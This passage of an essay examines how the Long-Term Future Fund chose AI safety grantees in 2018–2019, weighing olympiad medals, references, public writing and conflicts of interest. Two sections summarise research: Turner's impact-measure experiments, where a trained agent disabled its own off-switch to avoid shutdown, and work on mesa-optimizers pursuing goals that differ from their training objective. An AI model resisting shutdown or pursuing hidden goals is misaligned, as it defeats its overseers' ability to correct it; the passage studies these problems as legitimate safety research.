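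These studies also can't show that olympiad results are among the *best* predictors, because they don't compare them with the other evidence a funder could collect. Agarwal and colleagues compared medalists with university graduates, and they listed the predictive value of grades and entrance exams as an open question. Habryka thought that a few hours of working on a problem with someone revealed much more about their competence than a grant interview did. He might well have learned more about Lynn from a short piece of supervised alignment work than from a 2015 medal.

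Olympiad problems also leave out much of what researchers do. Agarwal and Gaule note that contestants know each problem has a solution, have only a few hours to find it, and can't read the literature or ask a colleague. Alignment researchers often had to work out what the problem was before they could try to solve it. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* quotes Goro Shimura, who avoided such difficult, tricky problems when he taught at a cram school. He thought that young people who were serious about mathematics would lose nothing by ignoring the olympiad. His view is compatible with the statistics, since a competition can predict success among its entrants even if other people don't need it to succeed. Agarwal and Gaule also say that people can become successful mathematicians without doing well at the IMO. A funder who relied heavily on medals would miss many of these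 people, including most women, who have historically made up less than 10 percent of IMO contestants.

The evidence applied less directly to Lynn's own case. Zhu and Habryka mentioned national and European competitions but not the IMO, whose contestants have usually already come through national rounds. The studies also followed people who succeeded mostly through university careers, whereas Zhu preferred a year of self-study to finishing a degree. If medals helped people mainly by getting them into better universities, they would predict little about someone who left. In their *Online Appendix* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule tested whether medals themselves improve long-term performance by comparing contestants who narrowly won a medal with those who narrowly missed it. They found no sign that a higher medal made a PhD more likely. This makes it more plausible that the scores reflect ability,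 but it doesn't show how that ability develops outside a university.

One of Agarwal and Gaule's results does support stipends. Contestants from low-income countries published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, and received 56 percent fewer citations. Lack of money may be part of the reason, and Agarwal and Gaule suggested fellowships for talented students. But those fellowships would pay for undergraduate and graduate study, which Lynn's grant was meant to replace.

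*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018) had circulated as a working paper before either grant, but Habryka cited no research on olympiads in his April or August explanation. His claim was a plausible guess about mathematical talent, but he stated it more strongly than the evidence allowed. An olympiad medal was a good reason to look more closely at an applicant but did not justify paying for a year of unsupervised study.

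### Housemates, friends and former colleagues

Lynn was living with Zhu at the time of the grant and helping him with odd jobs, an arrangement that lasted about a month and a half. Zhu disclosed this as a potential conflict of interest and included Habryka's comments to compensate for it.

Habryka's comments helped because he did not live with Lynn and could describe particular things Lynn had done for the summer programs. But Habryka had also dealt with Lynn before and liked him, so readers got a second friendly opinion rather than a stranger's assessment. Zhu had benefited from much the same help that Lynn might offer someone else as an unpaid assistant, which gave Zhu firsthand knowledge of Lynn's work and a reason to think well of it.

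Zhu disclosed personal ties in three of the four grants he explained that August. Besides Lynn's, these were grants to Alexander Siegenfeld, a friend since their undergraduate years at MIT, and to the note-taking company Roam Research, whose chief executive was a friend and former housemate. He added a second manager's comments only for Lynn. In the first round of EA Grants, by contrast, CEA staff stepped aside when they had a conflict of interest involving a finalist. Excluding Zhu completely would have lost what he knew about Lynn, but he could have described what he had seen and left the recommendation to a colleague.

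#### Connor Flexman

Habryka was in a similar position in April, when he recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house. Flexman was going to work with John Salvatier, an EA Grants recipient who was developing ways to transfer skills between experts in different fields. The project was only indirectly related to alignment. Habryka thought it might help people build better models of the world, and hoped Flexman would become a strong general researcher.

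Habryka was open about his reasons for hesitating. He was the main person behind the recommendation, he lived with Flexman, and he had not personally seen concrete, externally verifiable evidence of Flexman's judgment and competence. The combination worried him more than any one of them alone. A housemate with a strong publication record would have been a much easier case, because other people could have read the publications.

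Habryka went ahead because he and others he had talked to saw a lot of potential in Flexman, and because Salvatier strongly recommended him. Salvatier's opinion was informed, since he was already working with Flexman, but he wasn't neutral, because he had asked the Fund for money to hire him. Habryka sensibly gave the money to Flexman directly, so that Flexman could move to other research if the collaboration didn't suit him.

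When a reader asked what Flexman had done before, Habryka added that Flexman had managed money for a small independent hedge fund, run a research project for the Democracy Defense Fund, done some research at Brown University, and scored well in forecasting tournaments. The tournament results could have been the kind of verifiable evidence that Habryka said he lacked, but he didn't name the tournaments or give the scores.

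His colleagues were only a limited safeguard. Partway through the April round, the managers adopted a procedure that let each of them allocate 15 percent of the budget mostly at their own discretion, unless another manager vetoed it. Fifteen percent of the money distributed that round was about $131,000, more than six times Flexman's grant. Habryka did not say whether Flexman's grant came from this share or from the part of the budget that needed several managers' support.

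#### Three researchers Zhu learned from

Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo received $30,000 each, together about a tenth of the April round. All three were doing what MIRI calls deconfusion research, which tries to make unclear concepts precise enough to reason with. Zhu gave nearly the same reasons for each grant. He said the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the person. MIRI researchers would assess the quality of the work.

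Kunapuli wanted to study living things to understand two safety problems. Safe exploration means trying new behavior without causing a disaster, and robustness to distributional shift means continuing to work well when conditions change. He noted in his application that most mutations neither kill the organism nor destroy its ecosystem, although both are enormously complicated, and he hoped to learn how this works in nature. The comparison has an obvious weakness, since evolution continues even when vast numbers of individuals die, while many alignment researchers worry about a single failure from which nobody could recover. Kunapuli had spent a summer doing research at the New England Complex Systems Institute and six months as co-founder and chief operating officer of an AI hardware startup.

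Srinivasan hoped to prove what an AI system could and could not represent, based on its design and training. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, can represent only board patterns and possible future moves, so it cannot form a plan to take over the world. Developers can often see such limits intuitively, but Zhu argued that intuition would become unreliable as powerful systems found unexpected solutions and competing developers convinced themselves their products were safe. A proof would be much harder to rationalize away. AlphaGo is an easy example because its task is narrow, and the grant's value depended on whether Srinivasan could say anything comparable about more general systems.

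Zhu had co-founded a software company with Srinivasan, who was its chief technology officer and managed six engineers for two years. Zhu had therefore watched him work for far longer than Habryka had watched the applicants he barely knew. Zhu labeled his friendships as potential conflicts of interest in August, but he mentioned this close business relationship only as part of Srinivasan's background.

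Girardo was trying to identify the basic elements needed to represent hierarchical abstractions. Zhu mentioned Girardo's experience with several areas of mathematics and theoretical neuroscience, but described no earlier job, paper or project. But Girardo was the only one of the three whom a named specialist had recommended, the MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. For an outsider, that recommendation was stronger evidence than Zhu's enjoyment of his conversations with Girardo.

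Conversation can still be useful evidence because a manager can ask follow-up questions, look for weak points in an argument, and see how someone responds to an objection, none of which is possible with a written application. But Zhu could judge the ideas only as well as he understood the subject, so a fluent speaker who taught him something wrong might have impressed him just as much.

Asking MIRI to assess the work was a sensible response to this problem, because its researchers knew deconfusion research better than almost anyone. They were also more likely than a typical machine learning researcher to think it worth doing. Zhu didn't explain when they would assess the work, what standard they would use, or whether the Fund would publish the results. An assessment after a year could help the managers decide whether to renew a grant, but by then the Fund would have already paid the first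 $30,000. It could have paid part at the start and the rest after MIRI had seen some work.

After the August round, a reader asked the managers how they handled conflicts of interest when they discussed grants. In the same discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, another commenter was puzzled by the choice of recipients. This commenter most wanted to fund people who wrote interesting public posts and comments about AI safety on LessWrong.

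## Stipends for people with public work or a researcher's backing

The commenter noticed that most people who received AI safety research grants from the Fund in April and August had little or no online presence. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, the commenter named two exceptions, Alex Turner and David Manheim, and listed five people who seemed worth funding based on their posts and comments. One of the five, John Wentworth, received $30,000 in the next round.

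Six of the Fund's 2019 grants, totaling $153,000, went to newcomers who had already done some alignment work in public, had a researcher to vouch for them, or both. The managers had more evidence about these applicants than about Stag Lynn or Orpheus Lummis, although they still relied heavily on people they knew.

### Alex Turner's textbook reviews

Turner was a third-year PhD student in computer science at Oregon State University who supported himself with a teaching assistantship. In his application, which the Long-Term Future Fund quoted in April, he asked for one or more trimesters of funding to spend more time on alignment. He wanted to produce publishable work for his thesis and to think about two topics on MIRI's research agenda: corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it) and mild optimization (how to build a system that pursues a goal without going to extremes). He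 received $30,000.

Much of Turner's work so far was public. He had worked through many mathematics textbooks, reviewed them on LessWrong, and asked readers early on what he should study. He had also started on unsolved problems long before he finished the usually recommended background reading. Habryka wanted many others to follow this example. He praised Turner for writing clearly, asking for criticism early, and quickly making new contributions to research on impact measures, a topic on which Turner had recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team.

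Lummis had also planned to work through textbooks, but the Fund had to trust that this would happen. Turner had already worked through his, and a mathematician could judge from his reviews whether he had understood the material.

### A penalty for side effects

Impact measures are meant to prevent side effects, the problem the Gridworld team had worked on at the first AI Safety Camp. Turner's application mentioned the standard extreme case, a system that makes as many paperclips as it can. With a good limit on its impact, the system would make only a few thousand. He first proposed his own measure, attainable utility preservation, in a long 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*.

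*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) explains the problem of side effects using the example of a factory robot. Spilling paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. The designers can correct the robot's objective afterwards, but the new objective is useless if the robot can no longer achieve it.

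Their solution was to give the agent some extra goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays a penalty for changing how well it *could* achieve them. At each step, it compares an action with doing nothing:

- For each extra goal, it estimates the best score it could still achieve after the action, and the best score after doing nothing.
- It adds up the differences, counting gains and losses alike.
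- It divides the sum by the total score it could achieve after doing nothing.
- It multiplies the result by λ, a number that sets how cautious the agent is, and subtracts this from its ordinary reward.

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The scores below are invented, and each route counts as a single action.

| Extra goal | Best score after doing nothing | After going through the vase | After going around it |
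|---|---|---|---|
| Put the vase on a shelf | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Fill the vase with water | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Reach the door | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Total change | | 21 | 3 |

The robot gets a reward of 1 for the direct route and 0.9 for the detour, which takes longer. Without a penalty, it takes the direct route and breaks the vase. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty is 0.67 × 21/30, or about 0.47, for the direct route and 0.67 × 3/30, or about 0.07, for the detour. This leaves the direct route worth 0.53 and the detour worth 0.83, so the robot takes the detour.

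Two of these extra goals involve the vase, which makes the example easy. Surprisingly, the researchers could generate the extra goals at random. In their small simulated worlds, as few as five random goals were enough to make an agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. They argued that this works because an agent's ability to achieve one goal is often linked to its ability to achieve others. Turner told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that he had wanted to show that an agent could preserve its ability to do many things while knowing basically nothing about the goal people might eventually want it to pursue.

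Penalizing gains, such as getting closer to the door, helps discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent can achieve more when it is running than when somebody has switched it off. If gains weren't penalized, an agent that expected a shutdown could hide or disable the switch without penalty.

When Turner and colleagues tested a version of the agent that learned by trial and error, it still disabled the off-switch. Shutdown came only after two steps, so the difference looked small when the agent compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step. The researchers suggested comparing the results several steps later. With λ above 1, the agent was too cautious and never finished its task. The task ended when the agent reached its goal, and after that it couldn't achieve any of the extra goals, so it earned only 1 − λ for finishing.

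### Praise for the method and doubts about the research

Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment, and various researchers he had talked to agreed. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of how Turner worked and not of the research.

Habryka doubted Turner's result but was impressed by his reading, questions and early drafts. It is sensible to judge these separately when someone is at the start of a career, because they may change topics several times but keep the same habits. Habryka could do so only because Turner had worked in public, since a finished paper would have shown him only the result.

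Habryka had also talked to people in alignment whose judgment he trusted and who were excited about impact measures. Without their endorsement, he said, he probably wouldn't have recommended Turner's grant, or at least not one this large. He would have worried about drawing attention away from approaches he found more promising and bringing somewhat dubious philosophical assumptions into the field. He didn't spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view, so he mostly deferred to researchers he trusted. Turner's reviews were public, but Habryka didn't name these researchers or repeat their arguments, so outsiders couldn't check the advice he relied on.

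Turner also knew people in the field by then. CHAI listed him among its participants at the August 2018 workshop that Linda Linsefors attended with MIRI's interns. Alex Zhu, who soon became one of the Fund's managers, was also there with the MIRI group. This doesn't mean that Turner got the grant through connections.

Turner later came to share some of Habryka's pessimism. He wasn't very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI systems, partly because competition encourages developers to cut corners on safety. He still thought the research helped explain why an AI system might seek power, and included the 2019 paper in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report lists another $30,000 for his work on side effects. Researchers have kept building on the measure, most recently in *Calibrating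 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust λ while the system is running. The idea has been more fruitful than Habryka expected, though nobody has shown that it would restrain a very capable system.

Habryka made a similar judgment in August about David Manheim, who had a PhD in public policy and was not a newcomer. Manheim received $30,000 to spend two or three months on models of how governments and companies behave when AI creates serious risks. Habryka doubted the quality of much academic work on international relations and wasn't excited about the project, but he trusted Manheim's judgment about what to work on. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, Habryka probably wouldn't have recommended the grant if Manheim hadn't shared his thinking openly online, and would hesitate to fund him again if he stopped. He valued this openness because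 it let other people engage with Manheim's ideas. It matters most when a funder can't judge the subject, because other people can find mistakes much more easily in public work.

### Joar Skalse and a paper with five authors

Skalse was about to start the last year of a four-year degree in computer science and philosophy at Oxford. He had co-written a paper that alignment researchers were already discussing. Habryka considered it probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment in the previous twelve months.

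The paper deals with goals that an AI system might acquire during training. Developers of a modern AI model choose an objective, and a learning algorithm searches for a model that scores well on it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered what happens if the resulting model also searches, comparing possible plans and choosing the best according to an internal goal. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer. Its internal goal can differ from the developers' objective as long as both lead to the same behavior in training. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things will score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent will skillfully navigate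 to a red object instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues called matching the internal goal to the training objective "inner alignment", and matching the training objective to what people want "outer alignment". They compared the problem to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children, though they warned that this comparison would not survive intense scrutiny.

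Habryka had a stronger basis for his judgment here than with Turner. He had read the paper, kept using its terms, and found it helped him think about whether a program like AlphaGo could become dangerous if scaled up. He also thought clarifying concepts in this way was probably the most important kind of alignment research.

Habryka was less certain how much of the credit belonged to Skalse. The paper has five authors, and he said he didn't know exactly what Skalse had contributed. He thought all of them had put in significant effort except Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, who had supervised. He could probably have settled this by asking one of the co-authors. MIRI also supported the research, and the acknowledgements thank thirteen people by name for comments, including Paul Christiano and Linsefors. The paper was therefore good evidence that Skalse could contribute to strong research within a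 well-supported group, but weaker evidence of what he would do alone.

He received $10,000, the smallest grant the Fund would make. He planned to read machine learning research, replicate papers and build systems of his own, and he needed the money for three things:

- computing power to train large models and run long reinforcement learning experiments;
- living in Oxford during vacations, where he could work in the libraries and talk to researchers;
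- attending conferences and similar events.

Skalse had written a conceptual paper and was asking for money to learn practical skills. Habryka hoped the grant would lead to more research like the paper, but nothing in the paper showed that Skalse would be good at running experiments. This mattered little for such a small grant, and someone who writes about how training might go wrong would probably benefit from training some models. Skalse also risked less by taking his grant than Lynn did, because he would finish his degree whether or not the experiments went well. He already intended to work on AI safety after graduating, so the grant would probably do no more than help him start sooner.

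### References from an internship and a supervisor

The other four grants came in November 2019, and Habryka explained each in a few sentences. References from researchers appear in every explanation.

Vojtěch Kovařík received $43,000, the largest of the six grants. He had done research in mathematics and game theory and had just finished an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. He planned to spend a year visiting research organizations and exploring directions in AI safety. Habryka reported that an FHI researcher had said Kovařík seemed to have performed well there, "so it seemed good to allow him to try" moving into the field full time.

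An internship is a good test for a career change because the host sees the person do the new job. Kovařík had already shown that he could do research, so he only needed to show that he could do it on AI safety. But the published version of the reference is rather lukewarm for $43,000. Habryka gave no example of what Kovařík had worked on at FHI or what he had done well, though the managers may have heard more than they wrote down.

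Joe Collman received $10,000 to study AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which one made the better case. Researchers hope that people can judge a debate even when they couldn't have answered the question themselves. The aims in Collman's application were to improve his skills in AI safety and to explore questions about debate and related ideas. He would work alone, with guidance from David Krueger, whose reading group in Montreal Lummis had planned to join.

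Habryka wrote more about Krueger than about Collman. He thought Krueger was doing good work, and that having Collman work on things Krueger considered important was worth the small amount of money. He trusted Krueger largely because Krueger had collaborated with people he trusted at FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and 80,000 Hours. He said the managers had recommended the grant mostly because of referrals and testimonials, but he didn't say who had provided them or what Collman had done before. The decision therefore depended on several people's judgments, which a reader can't check.

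Krueger's promise to guide Collman was stronger evidence than an ordinary letter of recommendation. A letter takes perhaps an hour to write, but guiding a beginner takes many hours, and experienced researchers had very little time to spare, so Krueger presumably expected Collman to do something useful. Collman would also have someone to tell him when he was on the wrong track. Lummis had received the same amount of money without a named supervisor.

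Zhu had recommended a similar arrangement in August for Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, whom MIRI had offered an internship. Gietelink Oldenziel received $30,000 for about a year and a half of research after the internship, and he would regularly report to MIRI's researchers and get their comments. This was much longer than a camp or a stipend usually lasted, and MIRI could see how he worked before most of that time had passed.

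### The MIRI Summer Fellows Program

John Wentworth and Daniel Demski, who received $30,000 each, had both attended MIRI's summer program. MIRI ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) for mathematicians and programmers who wanted to make technical progress on alignment (MIRI, 2019). The fifth program ran from August 9 to 24, 2019, at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California, with free food and lodging.

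The fellows learned some of CFAR's techniques for clearer thinking and got an overview of AI safety as MIRI saw it. They then spent several days researching open questions alongside MIRI's staff. For the 2018 edition, which had a slightly different name, *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* listed 20 to 24 places and crash courses in subjects such as decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't yet worked out).

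MIRI chose the fellows through a written form and one or two Skype interviews. In the form, *MSFP 2019 participant application* (2019), MIRI left many questions optional and said it wanted a sense of each applicant "as a person and as a thinker". Applicants had to confirm that they could attend the whole program without distractions. The announcement ruled out appointments in other cities and large deadlines soon after the program.

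MIRI's program worked very well as a way to get references, though MIRI didn't present it as one. Researchers lived and worked with the fellows for about two weeks, and could see how the fellows chose a question and what they did when an idea failed. When a fellow later applied to the Fund, the managers could ask those researchers about the fellow's research. Zhu, by contrast, had lived with Lynn for a month and a half and had mainly learned how useful Lynn was at odd jobs.

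#### John Wentworth

At the 2019 program, Wentworth proposed research directions that excited MIRI's researchers, and he had a grant less than three months later. He wanted to develop a theory of abstraction, meaning how to describe a complicated system simply without losing what matters. He planned to test his ideas on real systems to find his mistakes quickly. The work was part of a larger problem, embedded agency, which concerns agents that exist within the world they are trying to understand.

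Wentworth was the only one of the November four for whom Habryka also cited public work. He had been posting his ideas on the Alignment Forum, and several leading researchers had discussed them in detail and commented favorably. Habryka called this one of the main reasons for the grant. It was better evidence than a private testimonial because anyone could read the posts and replies and judge whether the praise was deserved.

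#### Daniel Demski

Demski had attended MIRI's summer programs in 2017 and 2018, and CHAI's list for the August 2018 workshop includes him among MIRI's interns. This gave him a longer record than one two-week program could provide. Multiple researchers Habryka contacted were excited about research directions Demski had developed in those years, and people he had worked with at MIRI gave positive testimonials.

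He planned first to finish a joint paper on the foundations of decision theory, which had grown out of discussions at the 2018 program. The paper was meant to start with what an agent would prefer to do in each possible situation and work out how likely the agent must consider each situation to be. Suppose someone going out values having an umbrella at 8 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, and values going without one at 0 and 10. Using a newspaper as cover, valued at 3 and 4, is worse than the umbrella in either case, so a sensible person rules it out. Someone who takes the umbrella is acting as if the chance of rain is at least 5/13, or about 38 percent. Demski and his collaborators hoped to prove a general result of this kind, and thought they could do so without one or more of the usual assumptions about rational preferences.

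#### A small circle of referees

The Fund relied on MIRI's references, which in effect let MIRI make much of the selection. MIRI decided who could attend, taught the fellows its view of AI safety, and then told the Fund which of them had done well. Both Wentworth and Demski worked on subjects close to MIRI's own. MIRI's researchers were among the best judges of such work, but they would probably have been less enthusiastic about a fellow who thought MIRI's approach was mistaken.

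The Fund's ties to MIRI made this more of a concern. The Fund had given MIRI $50,000 in April, Zhu had been a research intern there, and Matt Fallshaw had spent part of his time at MIRI while he chaired the Fund. The managers noted each possible conflict of interest with an applicant in a shared spreadsheet, and the others decided whether the manager concerned should withdraw from voting. A referee's ties were harder to deal with, since a good referee had usually worked closely with the applicant. More opinions from researchers outside the circle would have helped.

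### People without time or contacts

The commenter asked why the Fund didn't support more people who wrote online, and one of the managers replied that few of them had applied. The manager was also most excited about people who took part in online discussion, though the managers might disagree with the commenter about which contributions indicated competence. Some of the grants had come from Zhu's networking with people interested in alignment, which tended to reach a different group.

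Jan Kulveit, who ran the summer school in Prague, gave another reason. Most alignment researchers posted little or nothing on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. He thought the people one met at private research retreats, or on visits to MIRI and FHI, were better on average than those who posted online. He knew many of these people, but he also organized such events and offered no figures. Even if he was right about the average, a funder choosing between two applicants could learn more from their writing than from where it had met them.

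One of the five writers on the commenter's list had been declined in the previous round. This person said that turning a promising idea into a post took a lot of work, because it meant filling gaps in the argument, reading what others had written, adding caveats and anticipating objections. A slow writer with a full-time job might manage very few posts a year, however good the ideas were. Turner wanted a grant because teaching left him too little time for research, but he had already written a great deal. Funders who expect public work from beginners ask them to do the first part unpaid, which favors people who have savings, work short hours or write unusually quickly.

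The same applicant thought the work was worth requiring, because people who did private research and never wrote it up gave others nothing to build on. The applicant was skeptical of funding such people unless they had produced good alignment research before. This is a strong argument for asking grantees to publish something by the end of a grant, but a weaker one for requiring posts from people who haven't yet had time to do any research.

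Requiring references excludes a different group, people with little access to researchers. The commenter who started the discussion couldn't easily get into private conversations about alignment, and mentioned workshops that didn't invite outsiders, workshops that were too expensive to travel to, and programs with eligibility rules. MIRI's program was free once a fellow arrived, but it had only a couple of dozen places and required more than two weeks in California.

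Habryka had defended a preference for people already in the network when he explained the Fund's April grant to Tegan McCaslin, who received $30,000 for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy after leaving AI Impacts. He argued that it was cheaper to help someone who had already shown skill and earned trust find a new place than to start with an outsider of similar ability, who would need a few years to understand the community and prove trustworthy. He also wanted good researchers to have enough money to try several organizations instead of having to take the first job that paid. The second argument applies equally to outsiders, who had no such money either. The first may well be correct about the cost of a single grant, but a fund that always follows it will never pay for the years in which an outsider becomes known, and will keep choosing from the same people.

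An outsider could try to earn references by writing in public, since a senior researcher may reply to a good post from a stranger. Wentworth's posts had drawn this kind of attention, although he had also attended MIRI's program. The applicant whom the Fund had declined suspected that people who wrote online were often slightly more isolated, and that they posted partly because they had no colleagues to give them feedback, which also left them with nobody to ask for a reference. By the time of the discussion, the applicant had published some posts and was preparing a more serious application for the next round, but still had no references.

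## What counted as evidence of promise

Applicants without references could still get funding on other evidence. Stag Lynn had olympiad results, Orpheus Lummis had run an event, and CEA's first recipients had scored well on a form that hid their names. The table lists each signal with some of the grants and places that depended on it, though many recipients had more than one signal.

| Signal | Who relied on it | Main weakness |
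|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | EA Grants, first round (Sastry, Leung, Kenton) | CEA had to guess the weights |
| Interview | EA Grants finalists, the first AI Safety Camp, MIRI's summer program | Short, and applicants try to look their best |
| Conversation | Kunapuli, Srinivasan, Girardo, Gietelink Oldenziel | Favors fluent speakers, and the manager may not know the subject |
| Reference | Kovařík, Collman, Demski, Flexman, Turner | Outsiders can't check it, and few people can give one |
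| Public work | Turner, Wentworth, Skalse | Takes unpaid time, and a joint paper hides who did what |
| Competition result | Lynn | Tests set problems with known solutions |
| Earlier program | Kovařík, Wentworth, Demski | Hands much of the choice to whoever ran the program |
| Initiative in organizing | Lummis, Lynn, the summer school and camp organizers | Says little about research ability |

John Wentworth appears twice and also had references, but these weren't three independent pieces of evidence, because some of the researchers who vouched for him had presumably met him at MIRI's program.

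Each signal takes effort from someone. A long conversation takes a manager's time, a good post takes the applicant's, and a summer program takes the time of the researchers who run it. Guests at the EA Hotel had to move to Blackpool, which showed only their dedication. The Fund's managers were volunteers with little time, so they relied on evidence that other people had already done the work to produce.

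The size of a grant had little to do with the strength of the evidence and seems to have followed the cost of the plan. David Girardo and Wentworth each received $30,000, although Girardo's public case was one reference and Alex Zhu's conversations with him. Joar Skalse had co-written one of Oliver Habryka's favorite papers of the year and received $10,000. CEA, by contrast, adjusted its 2017 grants to reflect its confidence in each score. Habryka did something similar for the forecasting platform Metaculus, which asked for $150,000 and received $70,000 because he wasn't confident enough to recommend the rest.

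The managers said much less about the people they turned down. When a reader asked why the Fund had supported only 23 of almost 100 applicants in April 2019, Habryka listed some common reasons in the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's original announcement. Some applicants hadn't considered how their project might do harm. Others had too weak a record for their plan, wanted to do something very ambitious with very little, or had apparently sent the same application to many funders. When he had no quick way to assess an applicant, he also rejected plans that seemed good, so a newcomer with a good plan could lose to someone a manager had met.

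### How much money went to newcomers

The Fund's four rounds from November 2018 to November 2019 totaled $1,852,347. The amount that went to newcomers depends on how "newcomer" is defined.

| What the count includes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The summer school, the unconference, three camps, and the Lummis, Lynn, Skalse, Kovařík and Collman grants | $216,500 | 12% |
| The above, plus Flexman, Kunapuli, Srinivasan, Girardo, Turner, Wentworth and Demski | $416,500 | 22% |
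| All of the above, plus McCaslin, Gietelink Oldenziel, Siegenfeld, Mindermann and a workshop on careers in AI governance | $591,382 | 32% |

The narrowest count includes only events for newcomers and grants whose stated purpose was study or a move into AI safety. It excludes people like Nikhil Kunapuli, who were new to the field but applied to do research. The widest count includes several people who already had some research training.

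Even the widest count leaves out some spending on skills. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Jess Whittlestone $75,080 in August for research on AI policy "while skilling up in technical ML" (machine learning). Robert Miles received $39,000 in April to make videos about alignment, partly to push himself to read the papers and become a technical researcher. Neither report divides the money between learning and other work. The counts also exclude EA Grants, the EA Hotel and the unpaid time of managers and camp organizers.

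In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave a total of $250,000 to three established organizations, the Center for Applied Rationality, MIRI and Ought. That was more than the Fund spent on newcomers in a year, if newcomers are counted narrowly. Stipends and camps were a minor part of the Fund's work, although they mattered a great deal to the people who received them.

### Why bet on unproven people?

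Habryka gave the theoretical argument in April while explaining the grant to MIRI. He expected the value of people and projects to be heavy-tailed, with a few accounting for much of the total. He thought the distribution was probably log-normal, in which advantages multiply instead of adding up. To take an invented figure, suppose a project one standard deviation above the median is worth 4.5 times as much as the median project. The average project is then worth about three times the median, and the best 5 percent produce about 44 percent of all the value. Any large multiple gives a similar result.

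This was originally an argument for giving more to the best organizations. Habryka reasoned that a project's staff and choice of problem change slowly, so a project that has done unusually well should remain a good use of money. But he found it hard to tell which projects were exceptionally good, and he thought a funder that needs to watch organizations work before it can judge them should support a broad range of them. He also worried that too much money could make an organization hire too fast or attract people who wanted the money. He remained confused and recommended only $50,000 for MIRI, whose finances were already solid.

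His objections make a better case for newcomers than his original argument does. A funder should concentrate its money on the most valuable people if it can identify them, but otherwise it has to try a number of people and see who does well.

The managers scored each application from −5 to +5, and almost every successful one had at least two fairly strong supporters and a total above 3. Habryka thought this system favored grants that everyone vaguely liked over grants that somebody was excited about, which is a drawback if a few exceptional results matter most. Partway through the round, the managers switched to individual budgets, which added one grant and removed another. A larger change was unlikely, because the same people were judging the same applications with the same information.

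#### Limited downside

Habryka often added that a grant was unlikely to do much harm, as he did for Lummis and Connor Flexman. Yet in the comments he wrote that he expected "the average grant to be net negative" if the managers funded plans requiring real skill without any checks beyond the application. Such harm goes well beyond the lost money, because a badly run event can put capable people off the field and weak research can distract others.

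These views are compatible if self-study is safer than most projects. Someone who abandons a textbook after two months has wasted a stipend and some time, but hasn't organized anything or misled anyone. This is a good reason to check students less thoroughly than camp organizers. It is less reassuring when a student gives up a degree to take the stipend, because the student then bears most of the loss.

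#### Tegan McCaslin's two grants

A funder can also learn about a grantee from a small first grant. McCaslin received her first grant, $30,000 in April, mainly because of her standing in the community and her need for time to find a job. Habryka had read a little of her research and found it promising, but he said this was not why he recommended her. If she applied again after six months to continue working alone, he would want to read much more of her research and ask how she had chosen her questions.

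She said in her application that she wanted to know whether AI capabilities were developing along the same path as biological evolution, how much computation evolution had used to produce intelligence, and whether anyone could forecast technology over long periods. She planned to test each idea for a few hours before choosing.

In November the Fund gave McCaslin another $40,000. By then Habryka had her early drafts, some comparing evolution with deep learning and others on forecasting technology ten or more years ahead. She had also worked with researchers he trusted, and he had received enough good testimonials to be comfortable. He could now compare her writing with what she had said she would do. This is much better evidence than membership in a community, though outsiders could not judge it until she published.

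### What a first grant has to achieve

In the April comments, Habryka estimated that each grant also cost $2,000 to $3,000 to process. He assumed that the work took one and a half full-time employees who could each have earned $150,000 a year elsewhere, and he added $18,000 per person for the tax on a $60,000 CEA salary. The total was $252,000 a year, or about $2,500 for each of 100 grants. He guessed that processing one additional grant would cost about half the average.

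A commenter objected that most of the $150,000 would never have gone to charity. Counting the CEA salary and a tenth of the outside salary gives $112,500 a year, or about $1,100 per grant. Habryka replied that the answer depended on whether one counted money held by institutions or by everyone who shared their aims, and he preferred the second. Neither estimate includes the managers' own work, which took about 80 hours for the April round.

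Overhead of $2,500 adds 25 percent to the cost of a $10,000 grant but only 8 percent to a $30,000 grant. Another commenter pointed out that this didn't justify a fixed minimum of $10,000. If a $5,000 grant does $50,000 worth of good, it is easily worth the paperwork.

McCaslin's amounts can show when a small first grant is worthwhile. The calculation below uses these assumptions:

- One newcomer in ten becomes a valuable researcher, which the table calls a success (invented).
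- A newcomer needs $70,000 in total to get there (invented; it is the sum of McCaslin's two grants).
- Each payment costs $2,500 to process (Habryka's estimate).
- When the funder splits the money, it reviews each person's work after the first $30,000 and decides whether to pay the other $40,000. The review itself is free (invented).

| How the funder pays | Average cost per newcomer | Cost per success |
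|---|---|---|
| $70,000 at once | $72,500 | $725,000 |
| In two parts, renewing every future success and 20% of the others | $44,400 | $444,000 |
| In two parts, renewing three-quarters of future successes and 20% of the others | $43,338 | $578,000 |
| In two parts, renewing everyone | $75,000 | $750,000 |

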